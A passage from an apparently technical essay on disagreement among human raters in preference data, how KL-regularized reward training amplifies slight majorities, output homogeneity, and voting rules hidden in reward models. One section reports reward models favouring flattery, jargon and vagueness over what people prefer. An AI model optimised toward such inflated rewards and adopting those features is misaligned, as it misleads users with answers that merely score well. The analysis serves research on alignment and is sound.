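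One dissenter is enough to make a pair contested, so slips alone could produce many contested pairs. Suppose one answer is plainly better in every pair and each rater picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Four raters would then all agree on only 66% of pairs, leaving 34% contested. On the kappa scale, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, slips at that rate would give about 0.64 for a simple two-way choice. Zhang and colleagues found less agreement than that, 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, even with a version of kappa that treats near misses leniently. Many raters must therefore have been unsure or had different preferences.

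To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten possible causes. An example can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
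| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |

They trace over 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests, and conclude that most reflect individual taste rather than raters' errors. Some of their examples are convincing. For instance, someone who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift could reasonably want either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

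Three authors judged the causes of disagreement themselves and tested their agreement on 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is moderate. The bigger problem is that they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. Their list has no entry for a rater's mistake, since the "errors" category refers to errors in the answers. If a rater clicks the wrong button and one answer is much longer, the pair will look like a disagreement about length.

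A comparison with uncontested pairs would help, because if these differ in length just as often, length explains little of the disagreement. Even when length is the cause, one rater may want more detail while another mistakes length for quality. The 75% is therefore best read as the share of contested pairs for which a reasonable explanation is available, whether or not that explanation is correct.

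### How reward models score contested answers

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. For one model, trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.22 when the pair was contested. They describe the gaps on contested pairs as similar to those on agreed ones, though for this model the contested gap is about halfway between the other two.

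Their other, clearer test checked whether contested pairs have smaller reward gaps than other pairs. When a significantly contested pair and another pair were drawn at random, the contested pair had the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, which is slightly below the 50% expected by chance. A developer therefore cannot find contested pairs by looking for close rewards.

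Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected far more ratings per answer. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, consists of real requests that have no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. For each request, 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, giving another 12,500 judgments. With so many raters, one person's mistake has little effect, yet people still often disagreed. On some pairs, their responses were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

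Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models and other systems. The correlation fell when they kept only answers of similar quality, or only the answers people disagreed about most. They conclude that the models are less well calibrated to people in these cases.

The conclusion is plausible, but the fall in correlation is weak evidence for it, because correlations fall whenever a sample covers a narrower range. Height predicts success in basketball quite well among all adults and much less well among professional players. The same thing happens here. To select answers of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues dropped those whose average rating was unusually high or low. If the averages follow a bell curve, their strictest filter keeps the middle 82% of answers and reduces the spread of ratings (their standard deviation) to 69% of what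 it was. The new correlation is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the original correlation and u is the ratio of the two spreads. A reward model that starts at 0.60 falls to 0.46, although it judges the remaining answers exactly as accurately as before.

Selecting contested answers has a similar effect. An answer can average close to 1 or 5 only if most raters agree, so contested answers have averages nearer the middle. For pairs, the restriction is built into the formula for disagreement. Jiang and colleagues measure disagreement as the share of raters who chose the less popular answer plus half the share who called a tie. This number is highest when the average preference is zero, so the most contested pairs also have the least difference to predict. A pair that all 25 raters call a tie gets the same maximum score as a pair that splits them evenly.

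The models may still be worse at judging these answers. A fairer test would compare the size of their errors in rating points, or check how well one group of raters' average ratings predict another group's on the same answers. If the correlation between the two groups falls as much as the correlation with the reward models, the models are not the cause of the drop.

### When the same person judges again

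None of the ratings so far show whether the raters would give the same answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked a chatbot. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

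These people changed their response about a third of the time, even though they were judging answers to their own questions, where they should have the most authority. If each person has a usual favorite, that rate implies they choose something else 20% of the time. Four raters who shared the same favorites and varied this much would disagree on 59% of pairs, compared with 39% in MultiPref, so inconsistency alone could account for the contested pairs. The comparison is rough, because a move from a preference to "about the same" counted as a change, and some of the changes may have been reasonable. The test also doesn't measure persistent disagreement, since no two people judged the same pair.

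*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that individual raters were much more consistent on a different task. People rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. Yet agreement between raters was low, at 0.37 for overall similarity on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that the disagreement between raters was persistent. But a one-point change is large enough to turn a slight preference into a tie, and judging similarity may be easier than judging quality.

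The same rater can be consistent on one part of a task and inconsistent on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express any preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases where someone had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases involved no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, 4 confusion about the task, and 1 a genuine but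 unsettled preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the scores differed, so we can't tell from them how common such changes are. Some of the changes may also be reasonable. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers point out that the answer could fairly count as balanced or as evasive.

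### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. Whether this is strong evidence that much disagreement is noise depends on what they mean by "inconsistent".

The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not measure consistency from repeat ratings. They instead grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much that person's ratings varied within random sets of prompts. They count people whose ratings varied relatively little within themes as consistent.

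This measure favors raters who judge by topic. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a high score and every privacy prompt a low one looks very consistent. A rater who distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a dangerous one looks less consistent, even if she would give the same scores again a week later. Since Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, the second rater may well be more careful.

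The 18.6% is also hard to match with the detailed results. Ghafouri and colleagues drew five raters at a time and compared their majority verdicts with those of the full pool. Verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the headline figure. Because verdicts changed in both cases, the results suggest that choosing any half of the raters can alter some verdicts, and a randomly chosen half would show how many. The more consistent half gave ratings that were 13 points higher on average, but this doesn't show which half was right. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a small shift can reverse a majority.

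A smaller analysis in the same paper is better evidence of error. It used three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The two scores a person gave to a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help disabling a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. It is hard to think of a reasonable weighting that would explain this. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate.

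### Raters who check their own reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to separate error from reasonable variation, using a logic task. Four raters read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the second was true, false or undetermined, given the first. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

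In one example, the first statement is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two raters answered "undetermined" because the first statement gives no maximum, and they later stood by that answer. One rater answered "true" and another "false", and both later rejected their own explanations, though two colleagues still accepted the explanation for "false".

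Raters upheld 89% of their own explained labels, and a majority of their colleagues upheld 83%. In 188 of the 500 items, at least one label was no longer defended by any rater who had chosen it. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 once raters had removed their own mistakes, and to 1.28 if colleagues decided instead. Full agreement would give an average of 1, so by this measure about two-thirds of the variation remained after the raters' own review and a little over a third after their colleagues'.

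This procedure roughly checks whether a view would hold up under full information, because raters see the competing reasons before they decide. Raters may have been too lenient, since accepting that an explanation makes sense is easier than defending a label against the alternatives. They may also have been too strict with a colleague's unusual but sound reading. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the items came from a set on which earlier raters had disagreed, and the raters were graduate students in computational linguistics and the study's first author.

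*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed these data to see whether mistakes depended more on the item or on the rater. If a mistake means departing from the consensus, the odds of making one were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. If it means rejecting one's own earlier label, raters differed a great deal, but the item made almost no difference. Raters were actually less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues conclude that several coherent readings describe the task better than a single correct answer does.

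Raters can agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as judging by how many words the two statements have in common. Raters also have individual habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that one of its four raters chose "undetermined" more often than the rest, while another chose "false" most often. The first rater may have a stricter standard of proof, or may tend to avoid committing to an answer. With only four raters, it is also difficult to tell people who hold firm views from people who are lenient when judging their own work.

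### From facts to moral questions

Raters agree somewhat more about factual topics than about matters of taste. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for law, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. A report on a factual question can still be too long, badly organized or unclear, so raters who agree on the facts can prefer different reports. For computer code, developers can often check whether a program works by running it, which leaves raters to judge qualities such as readability.

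Matters of taste can also produce considerable agreement. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgments from experts. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items in pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items one at a time. The experts gave the highest or lowest score between 10% and 81% of the time. Part of what looks like a difference in taste is therefore a difference in how people use the scale. In HelpSteer2, a rater who favors extreme scores will seem to have stronger preferences than a cautious rater with the same opinions.

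On moral questions, the PluriHarms ratings show wide disagreement, mainly about prompts of middling to fairly high harmfulness. Li and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds and psychological traits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when they allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%. The rest may include real disagreement, because people with the same age, politics and education can still weigh harms differently. Adapting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of their judgments, so at least part of the disagreement carries over from one prompt to the next. Some of that improvement could come from raters' habits of giving high or low scores rather than from differences in moral outlook.

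How developers clean the data also affects how divided raters seem. *Style Over Substance* (2023) discusses a widely cited figure of about 80% agreement between human raters and language model judges, which falls to about 60% when ties and inconsistent votes are included. Excluding those votes removes careless answers, but also ties from people who had good reason not to choose.

### What share is reasonable?

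For preferences between answers, the most important missing number is how often raters change their own choices on the pairs they disagree about. In the research-report study, two experts differed on about 29% of pairs. If an expert would change her own answer 10% of the time when asked again, about two-thirds of that disagreement would be persistent. At 20%, only 30% of it would be, and at 29%, none would. The chatbot users who judged their own questions again changed their responses 32% of the time, but they were not experts and were doing a different task.

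Biases persist too, so even a precise figure for persistent disagreement would not give the share that is reasonable. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' review of reasons partly addresses this problem. It supports an estimate that between one-third and two-thirds of disagreement is reasonable, but only for logic questions already known to be disputed. For preferences, Zhang and colleagues' results make it likely that a good part of the disagreement is reasonable, but don't show whether that part is a fifth or four-fifths. Developers could narrow this down by asking a few hundred raters to judge the same contested pairs twice, then once more after seeing the other side's reasons.

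## What training does with a slight majority

Once the reward model scores the warm letter A above the clear letter B, the developer trains a language model to get high scores. Even if only a modest majority of raters preferred A, the trained model can end up writing almost nothing but warm letters. The size of this effect depends largely on one number that the developer chooses.

### From a reward gap to the model's odds

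Written out, the objective is the expected reward minus a penalty of strength β (beta) for moving away from the starting model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting one.

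To find the best π, imagine shifting a tiny amount of probability from B to A. Per unit shifted, the expected reward rises by r(A) − r(B), and the penalty rises by β times the difference between ln [π(A)/π₀(A)] and ln [π(B)/π₀(B)]. At the optimum the two changes must be equal, since otherwise a further shift would improve the result. Rearranging gives

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

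The trained odds are the starting odds times the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. DPO aims at the same result.

A 70/30 split gives a reward gap of 0.85. If the starting model is equally likely to write either letter and β is 1, the trained model writes A 70% of the time, just as often as raters choose it. If β is 0.1, the raters' odds of 7 to 3 go to the tenth power, which is about 4,800 to 1. Other splits behave similarly:

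| Raters' split | Share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

If 100 raters split 55 to 45 between two letters by chance, training with a β of 0.1 makes the model write the majority's letter seven times as often as the other.

A developer could avoid this by setting β to 1, but the model would then copy the raters' mistakes too. Five in 100 raters chose the poor letter C over A, so the model would write C once for every 19 times it wrote A. At a β of 0.1, the model would practically never write C, but it would almost never write B either. A β of 0.5 is a compromise: the model would write C once for every 361 A's, and B would make up about 16% of the good letters. Any β low enough to suppress the mistakes also shrinks the minority's share,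 because the reward does not record which dissenters were mistaken.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning one or a few answers when many would do. The researchers describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of only 0.1 gives odds of about 10^43 to 1. These figures depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Still, the researchers argue that a model can collapse because training has succeeded, since giving nearly the same answer every time often maximizes the objective.

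*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the formula differently. It proves that every answer the starting model could write keeps some probability, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak because the remaining probability can be very small. At odds of 4,800 to 1 against a clear letter, a thousand requests would have only a 19% chance of producing even one.

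The starting odds matter as well. Suppose the starting model writes clear letters four times as often as warm ones, and 70 in 100 raters prefer warm ones. At a β of 1, the trained model still writes mostly clear letters, and 37% are warm. At 0.1, it writes about 1,200 warm letters for every clear one. The two are equally common when β is about 0.61. The same ratings can therefore produce a model that favors either style, depending on β, a setting unrelated to letter style.

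### Exactly equal rewards

When two letters have exactly the same reward, the exponential term equals 1, so the trained odds equal the starting odds for any β. If the starting model wrote nine warm letters for each clear one, the trained model will too. An even split between raters therefore preserves the model's original ratio rather than producing an even split in the output.

Real training can miss that ideal result. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, giving both answers the same reward. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favored. Under the formula, 2 could never overtake 1, so any run that settled on 2 must have drifted there during training.

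Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. A model learns from the answers it produces, so common answers get larger updates. Suppose A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, and the model writes A 45% of the time, B 5% and C 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B each earn 0.5 more than average. In their equation, the log-odds of A over B rise at a rate of 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.2, even though A and B earn the same reward. The rise slows as C becomes rare, because the average reward approaches 1. The equation leaves out the penalty, which would pull the odds back toward their starting value.

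It is unclear how well the penalty does this in practice. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, simulated a choice among 100 actions with two equally rewarded groups. Ordinary training with any positive penalty kept both groups. They mainly study a newer method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that is shown one of the model's correct answers. Even the ideal result of this method can widen the gap between equally good answers, because the copy favors answers like the one it was shown, which is usually a common one. In the simulation, the model trained this way collapsed onto one group at every penalty they tried.

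Collapse was also much milder when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model on ordinary chat requests and tested it on creative ones. The model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer on average before training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard methods, differences well within the margin of error. With their method, it gave between 4.1 and 4.6. This method adds a bonus for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that all answers scoring above a chosen cutoff become equally likely. For the letters, this would make A and B equally common despite the 70/30 split, provided that the developer set the cutoff below the scores of A and B and above that of C.

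### A preference for familiar text

Ties may also be less common than they should be, because raters can prefer one of two equally good responses for reasons other than quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to prefer familiar text, citing psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read.

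To test this, they took answers that raters had scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt. They measured an answer's familiarity as the average probability per word fragment that a large language model gave it before any training on human preferences. The more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Being one standard deviation more familiar multiplied an answer's odds of scoring higher by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the language model, which would turn an even split into about 59/41.

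They found the same tendency in four more datasets, where the preferred answer was the more familiar one 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because they did not match those answers for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset.

Even in the main test, equally correct answers may differ in quality. Familiar wording is often clearer, and a rater who finds an easy-to-follow answer more helpful is not making a mistake. The result shows that familiarity predicts preference when correctness is equal. Whether the preference is a bias depends on how much of it remains among answers that are equally clear and well organized, which the test did not measure.

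Either way, training would amplify the majority. At a β of 0.1, a 59/41 split multiplies the odds of the model giving the majority's answer over the other by about 38. The familiar answer is also likely to start ahead, since "familiar" here means probable under a model that has not yet learned from raters. If its odds started at 4 to 1, they would end at about 150 to 1.

According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, if raters reward familiarity with weight α and the answers are otherwise equally good, the trained probabilities are proportional to the starting ones raised to the power 1 + α/β. They estimate α at about 0.6, but that estimate uses the average log-probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 200 fragments, the estimate therefore has to be divided by 200, which makes the exponent 1.03 instead of 7 at a β of 0.1. An exponent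 of 1.03 can still matter, because the log-probabilities of two long answers can differ by a lot, but it is far from a complete collapse onto the most familiar answer.

### Do language models give similar answers?

If training amplifies slight majorities, models should repeat themselves on requests with many good answers. Jiang and colleagues, who also collected the human ratings in Infinity-Chat, had many models answer 100 such requests 50 times each. To measure how similar the answers were, they used a program to convert each one into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto about success and wealth, two versions of the Qwen model both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock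 Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reexamined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) and found that the report of two clusters was wrong. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. The rest made a wide range of other comparisons. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 81% mentioned a river. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried, so time was a favorable example for the original claim.

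This correction makes the answers look more concentrated in one respect, since one idea dominates instead of two. But the answers also include many rare ideas, which suggests that the models can still produce alternatives. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for something less obvious, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were still as good. Even so, the result undermines the original paper's case that only changes to training could solve the problem.

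Their criticism of the similarity scores is more important. Jiang and colleagues compared a score of 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 they found for answers to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than 0.2, because they share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues accept in the current version of their paper that the figure is only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs of answers to the same request in general exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. So there is real repetition, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

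Nobody knows how this compares with what people write, and people have also likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also point out that nobody has validated a measure of variety on requests and answers like these.

Models can even be too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared the variety of people's answers with that of four small models already trained to follow instructions. For three of the models, two answers to a survey question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, while the fourth model was close to the human level. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Further training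 on human answers moved the models toward the human level from both directions. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four typically came within 10% of it.

Training a model to imitate people should turn a 70/30 split in the data into a 70/30 split in the output, and more data brings the output closer to that split. Maximizing a reward with a small β enlarges the majority instead. More ratings would make the estimate of the 0.85 reward gap more precise, but the model would still end up favoring the majority's choice by 4,800 to 1.

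The similarity studies don't show that preference training causes the similarity, because neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues compared the same models before and after it. Skobelev and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to testing this. Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions. Karouzos and colleagues found that some models lost most of their variety during instruction tuning, before any preference training, and others during DPO.

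### Is the error harmless?

A developer might reply that treating a 70/30 split as a difference in quality does no harm, because if A and B are on a par, a model that always writes A always writes a good letter.

This defense holds for one user and one pair of letters. A widow who receives A gets a good letter, no worse than B, and it makes no difference to her whether the odds were 7 to 3 or 4,800 to 1. A user who wants a plainer letter can ask for one. The defense fails only when we consider many users, the same user over time, or other requests.

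#### Many users

Suppose twenty of the widow's friends use the same model. They all send her warm letters with much the same phrases, and the twentieth comforts her less than it would have on its own. Although each letter is as good as its alternative, the set is worse than a mixed one would have been.

Some evidence suggests that people's work becomes more alike when they use AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that help from AI could improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar. Skobelev and colleagues cite that study, along with others that found less variety in essays people wrote with a language model and in ideas different people developed with ChatGPT. These results support the claim that variety falls, but they don't show that evenly matched pairs in the ratings are the cause. Evidence of lasting harm to human creativity is weaker still, and Schaeffer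 and colleagues call it inconclusive.

The loss may also be fairly easy to reduce. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. But the method helps only people who think to ask for this, or whose software asks for them.

#### The same minority every time

Suppose that 70 users put a weight of 0.6 on warmth and 30 put a weight of 0.4 on it. If a model always writes A, each person in the minority loses 0.8 points per letter. One such loss is trivial, but all the losses fall on the same 30 people, and they recur on every request where warmth and clarity conflict.

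Writing each letter in proportion to its supporters would not obviously be better. If everyone asks for one letter and the model always writes A, the minority loses 24 points in total and the majority loses nothing. A 70/30 mixture spreads the loss more evenly but raises it to 33.6 points, 16.8 for each group, because many people on both sides get the letter they like less. Giving each user the letter she prefers would eliminate the loss, but it would require information about her preference.

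The evidence for this objection is mostly indirect. The objection requires people's preferences to carry over from one request to the next. Li and colleagues improved safety models by adapting them to individual raters, which suggests that some preferences do. The objection also requires the losses to add up enough for people to notice. The studies of similar answers don't measure this, since they compare texts and not how satisfied different groups of users are.

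#### Features that spread to other requests

The defense depends on the model's answer being good. That can stop being true when the reward model learns from evenly matched pairs and applies what it learned to other pairs. Suppose raters have no strong view about most pairs but choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The reward model may then learn to add about 0.4 for extra length. Now suppose that padding a letter with empty phrases makes it worse by 0.3. Unless the reward model has seen enough padded letters to distinguish padding from useful length, it scores the padded version 0.1 higher. At a β of 0.1, a language model that should favor the original by 20 to 1 will instead favor the padded version by almost 3 to 1.

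This objection has the most direct evidence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They asked three people which version was better, then scored the same pairs with four reward models. On average, the models they tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with the majority more than half the time.

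Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because when people are evenly divided, the majority vote of three is nearly random and any model will disagree with it about half the time. A better measure is the difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version, which averaged 20.5 percentage points. The conflict was milder for lists, because people liked them too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The training data leaned only slightly toward jargon, but the reward models preferred it much more strongly, including on pairs where people preferred plain language. Further training on examples that marked the exaggerated versions as worse cut the average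 difference between the models and people from 20.5 to 10 points, so training data can at least change these preferences.

They did not show that the lean toward jargon came from evenly matched pairs. Answers with jargon may have won because they were more accurate, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon instead. Length is a more likely tie-breaker, since it was the most common possible cause of disagreement in both datasets that *Diverging Preferences* examined. They also tested only the reward models. Training a language model on those scores would encourage jargon even where it makes an answer harder to understand, and a smaller β would strengthen that effect.

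## Combining raters who disagree into one ranking

To train a language model on a single reward, a developer has to combine raters' conflicting choices into one ranking of the possible answers. The right method depends on why the raters disagree. If they are reporting a fact and some get it wrong, pooling their reports is a good way to find the truth. If they reasonably prefer different answers, there may be no single correct ranking to find.

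### When the majority is probably right

The classic argument for pooling is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 3 is right 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

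The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why these assumptions rarely hold together. Raters who never speak to each other still read the same two letters, and padding that misleads one will probably mislead others, so their errors are not independent. Looking separately at misleading and ordinary questions makes independence more plausible, but on misleading questions each rater is more often wrong than right. Suppose nine questions in ten are ordinary, and each rater is right 60% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the misleading ones. A majority vote of 101 raters will be right on about 98% of the ordinary questions but only 2% of the misleading ones, compared with 40% for a single rater.

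The theorem also needs one of the options to be correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption. When raters compare letter A with the poor letter C, one option is correct, so 95 votes in 100 for A are good evidence that A is better. But if A and B are on a par, a rater who prefers A is neither right nor wrong about which is better. Since raters then have no probability of being right, the theorem doesn't apply, and 70 votes in 100 for A are no evidence that A is better.

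A developer could instead ask which letter most users would prefer. That question has a correct answer even if neither letter is better, and a large panel might find it. But even if most users prefer A, that does not settle whether a model should write A for everyone. The developer needs another reason, such as giving everyone an equal say or making people more satisfied overall. Voting rules differ in how well they serve these aims, and standard reward learning already uses one of these rules.

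### The voting rule inside the standard model

Take three answers, X, Y and Z, and 100 raters with firm preferences. Of these, 55 rank X first, Y second and Z third, while the other 45 rank Y first, Z second and X third. If every rater compares every pair, the votes are:

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| X against Y | 55 to 45 |
| X against Z | 55 to 45 |
| Y against Z | 100 to 0 |

Y gets 145 votes, X gets 110 and Z gets 45. The Bradley-Terry model puts Y first, 0.53 ahead of X, and predicts that 63% of raters prefer Y to X, although 55% prefer X. If the developer removes Z, X comes first with a lead of 0.20, even though no rater has changed their mind about X and Y. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and equal starting odds, training on all three answers makes the language model 200 times as likely to produce Y as X. Without Z in the data, it is 7 times as likely to produce X as Y.

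This is another case of ranking by total wins, known as the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks options this way when choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was. As in the earlier fit of three letters, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so the option with more wins must have the higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

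The result depends on which answers the developer compares. If X and Y are equally common in the data, Y comes first whenever Z makes up more than a tenth of the sampled answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups liked each response, then varied how often each response would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top response for 9%. These rates may differ for answers from a language model, but more data would not remove the effect.

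Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features that many answers share, so raising one answer's score also changes the scores of others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that the fitted model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

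Developers can also change the rule, sometimes without intending to. Some replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats, so X comes first here. *Differential Voting* (2026) finds that different training losses reproduce different voting rules. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that designers may therefore adopt a voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral.

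### Why anonymous choices hide how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Leaving out this information is slightly better for them but much worse for the students who need the money. Mentioning the grants gives a higher average benefit, but training on the pooled choices teaches the chatbot to leave them out.

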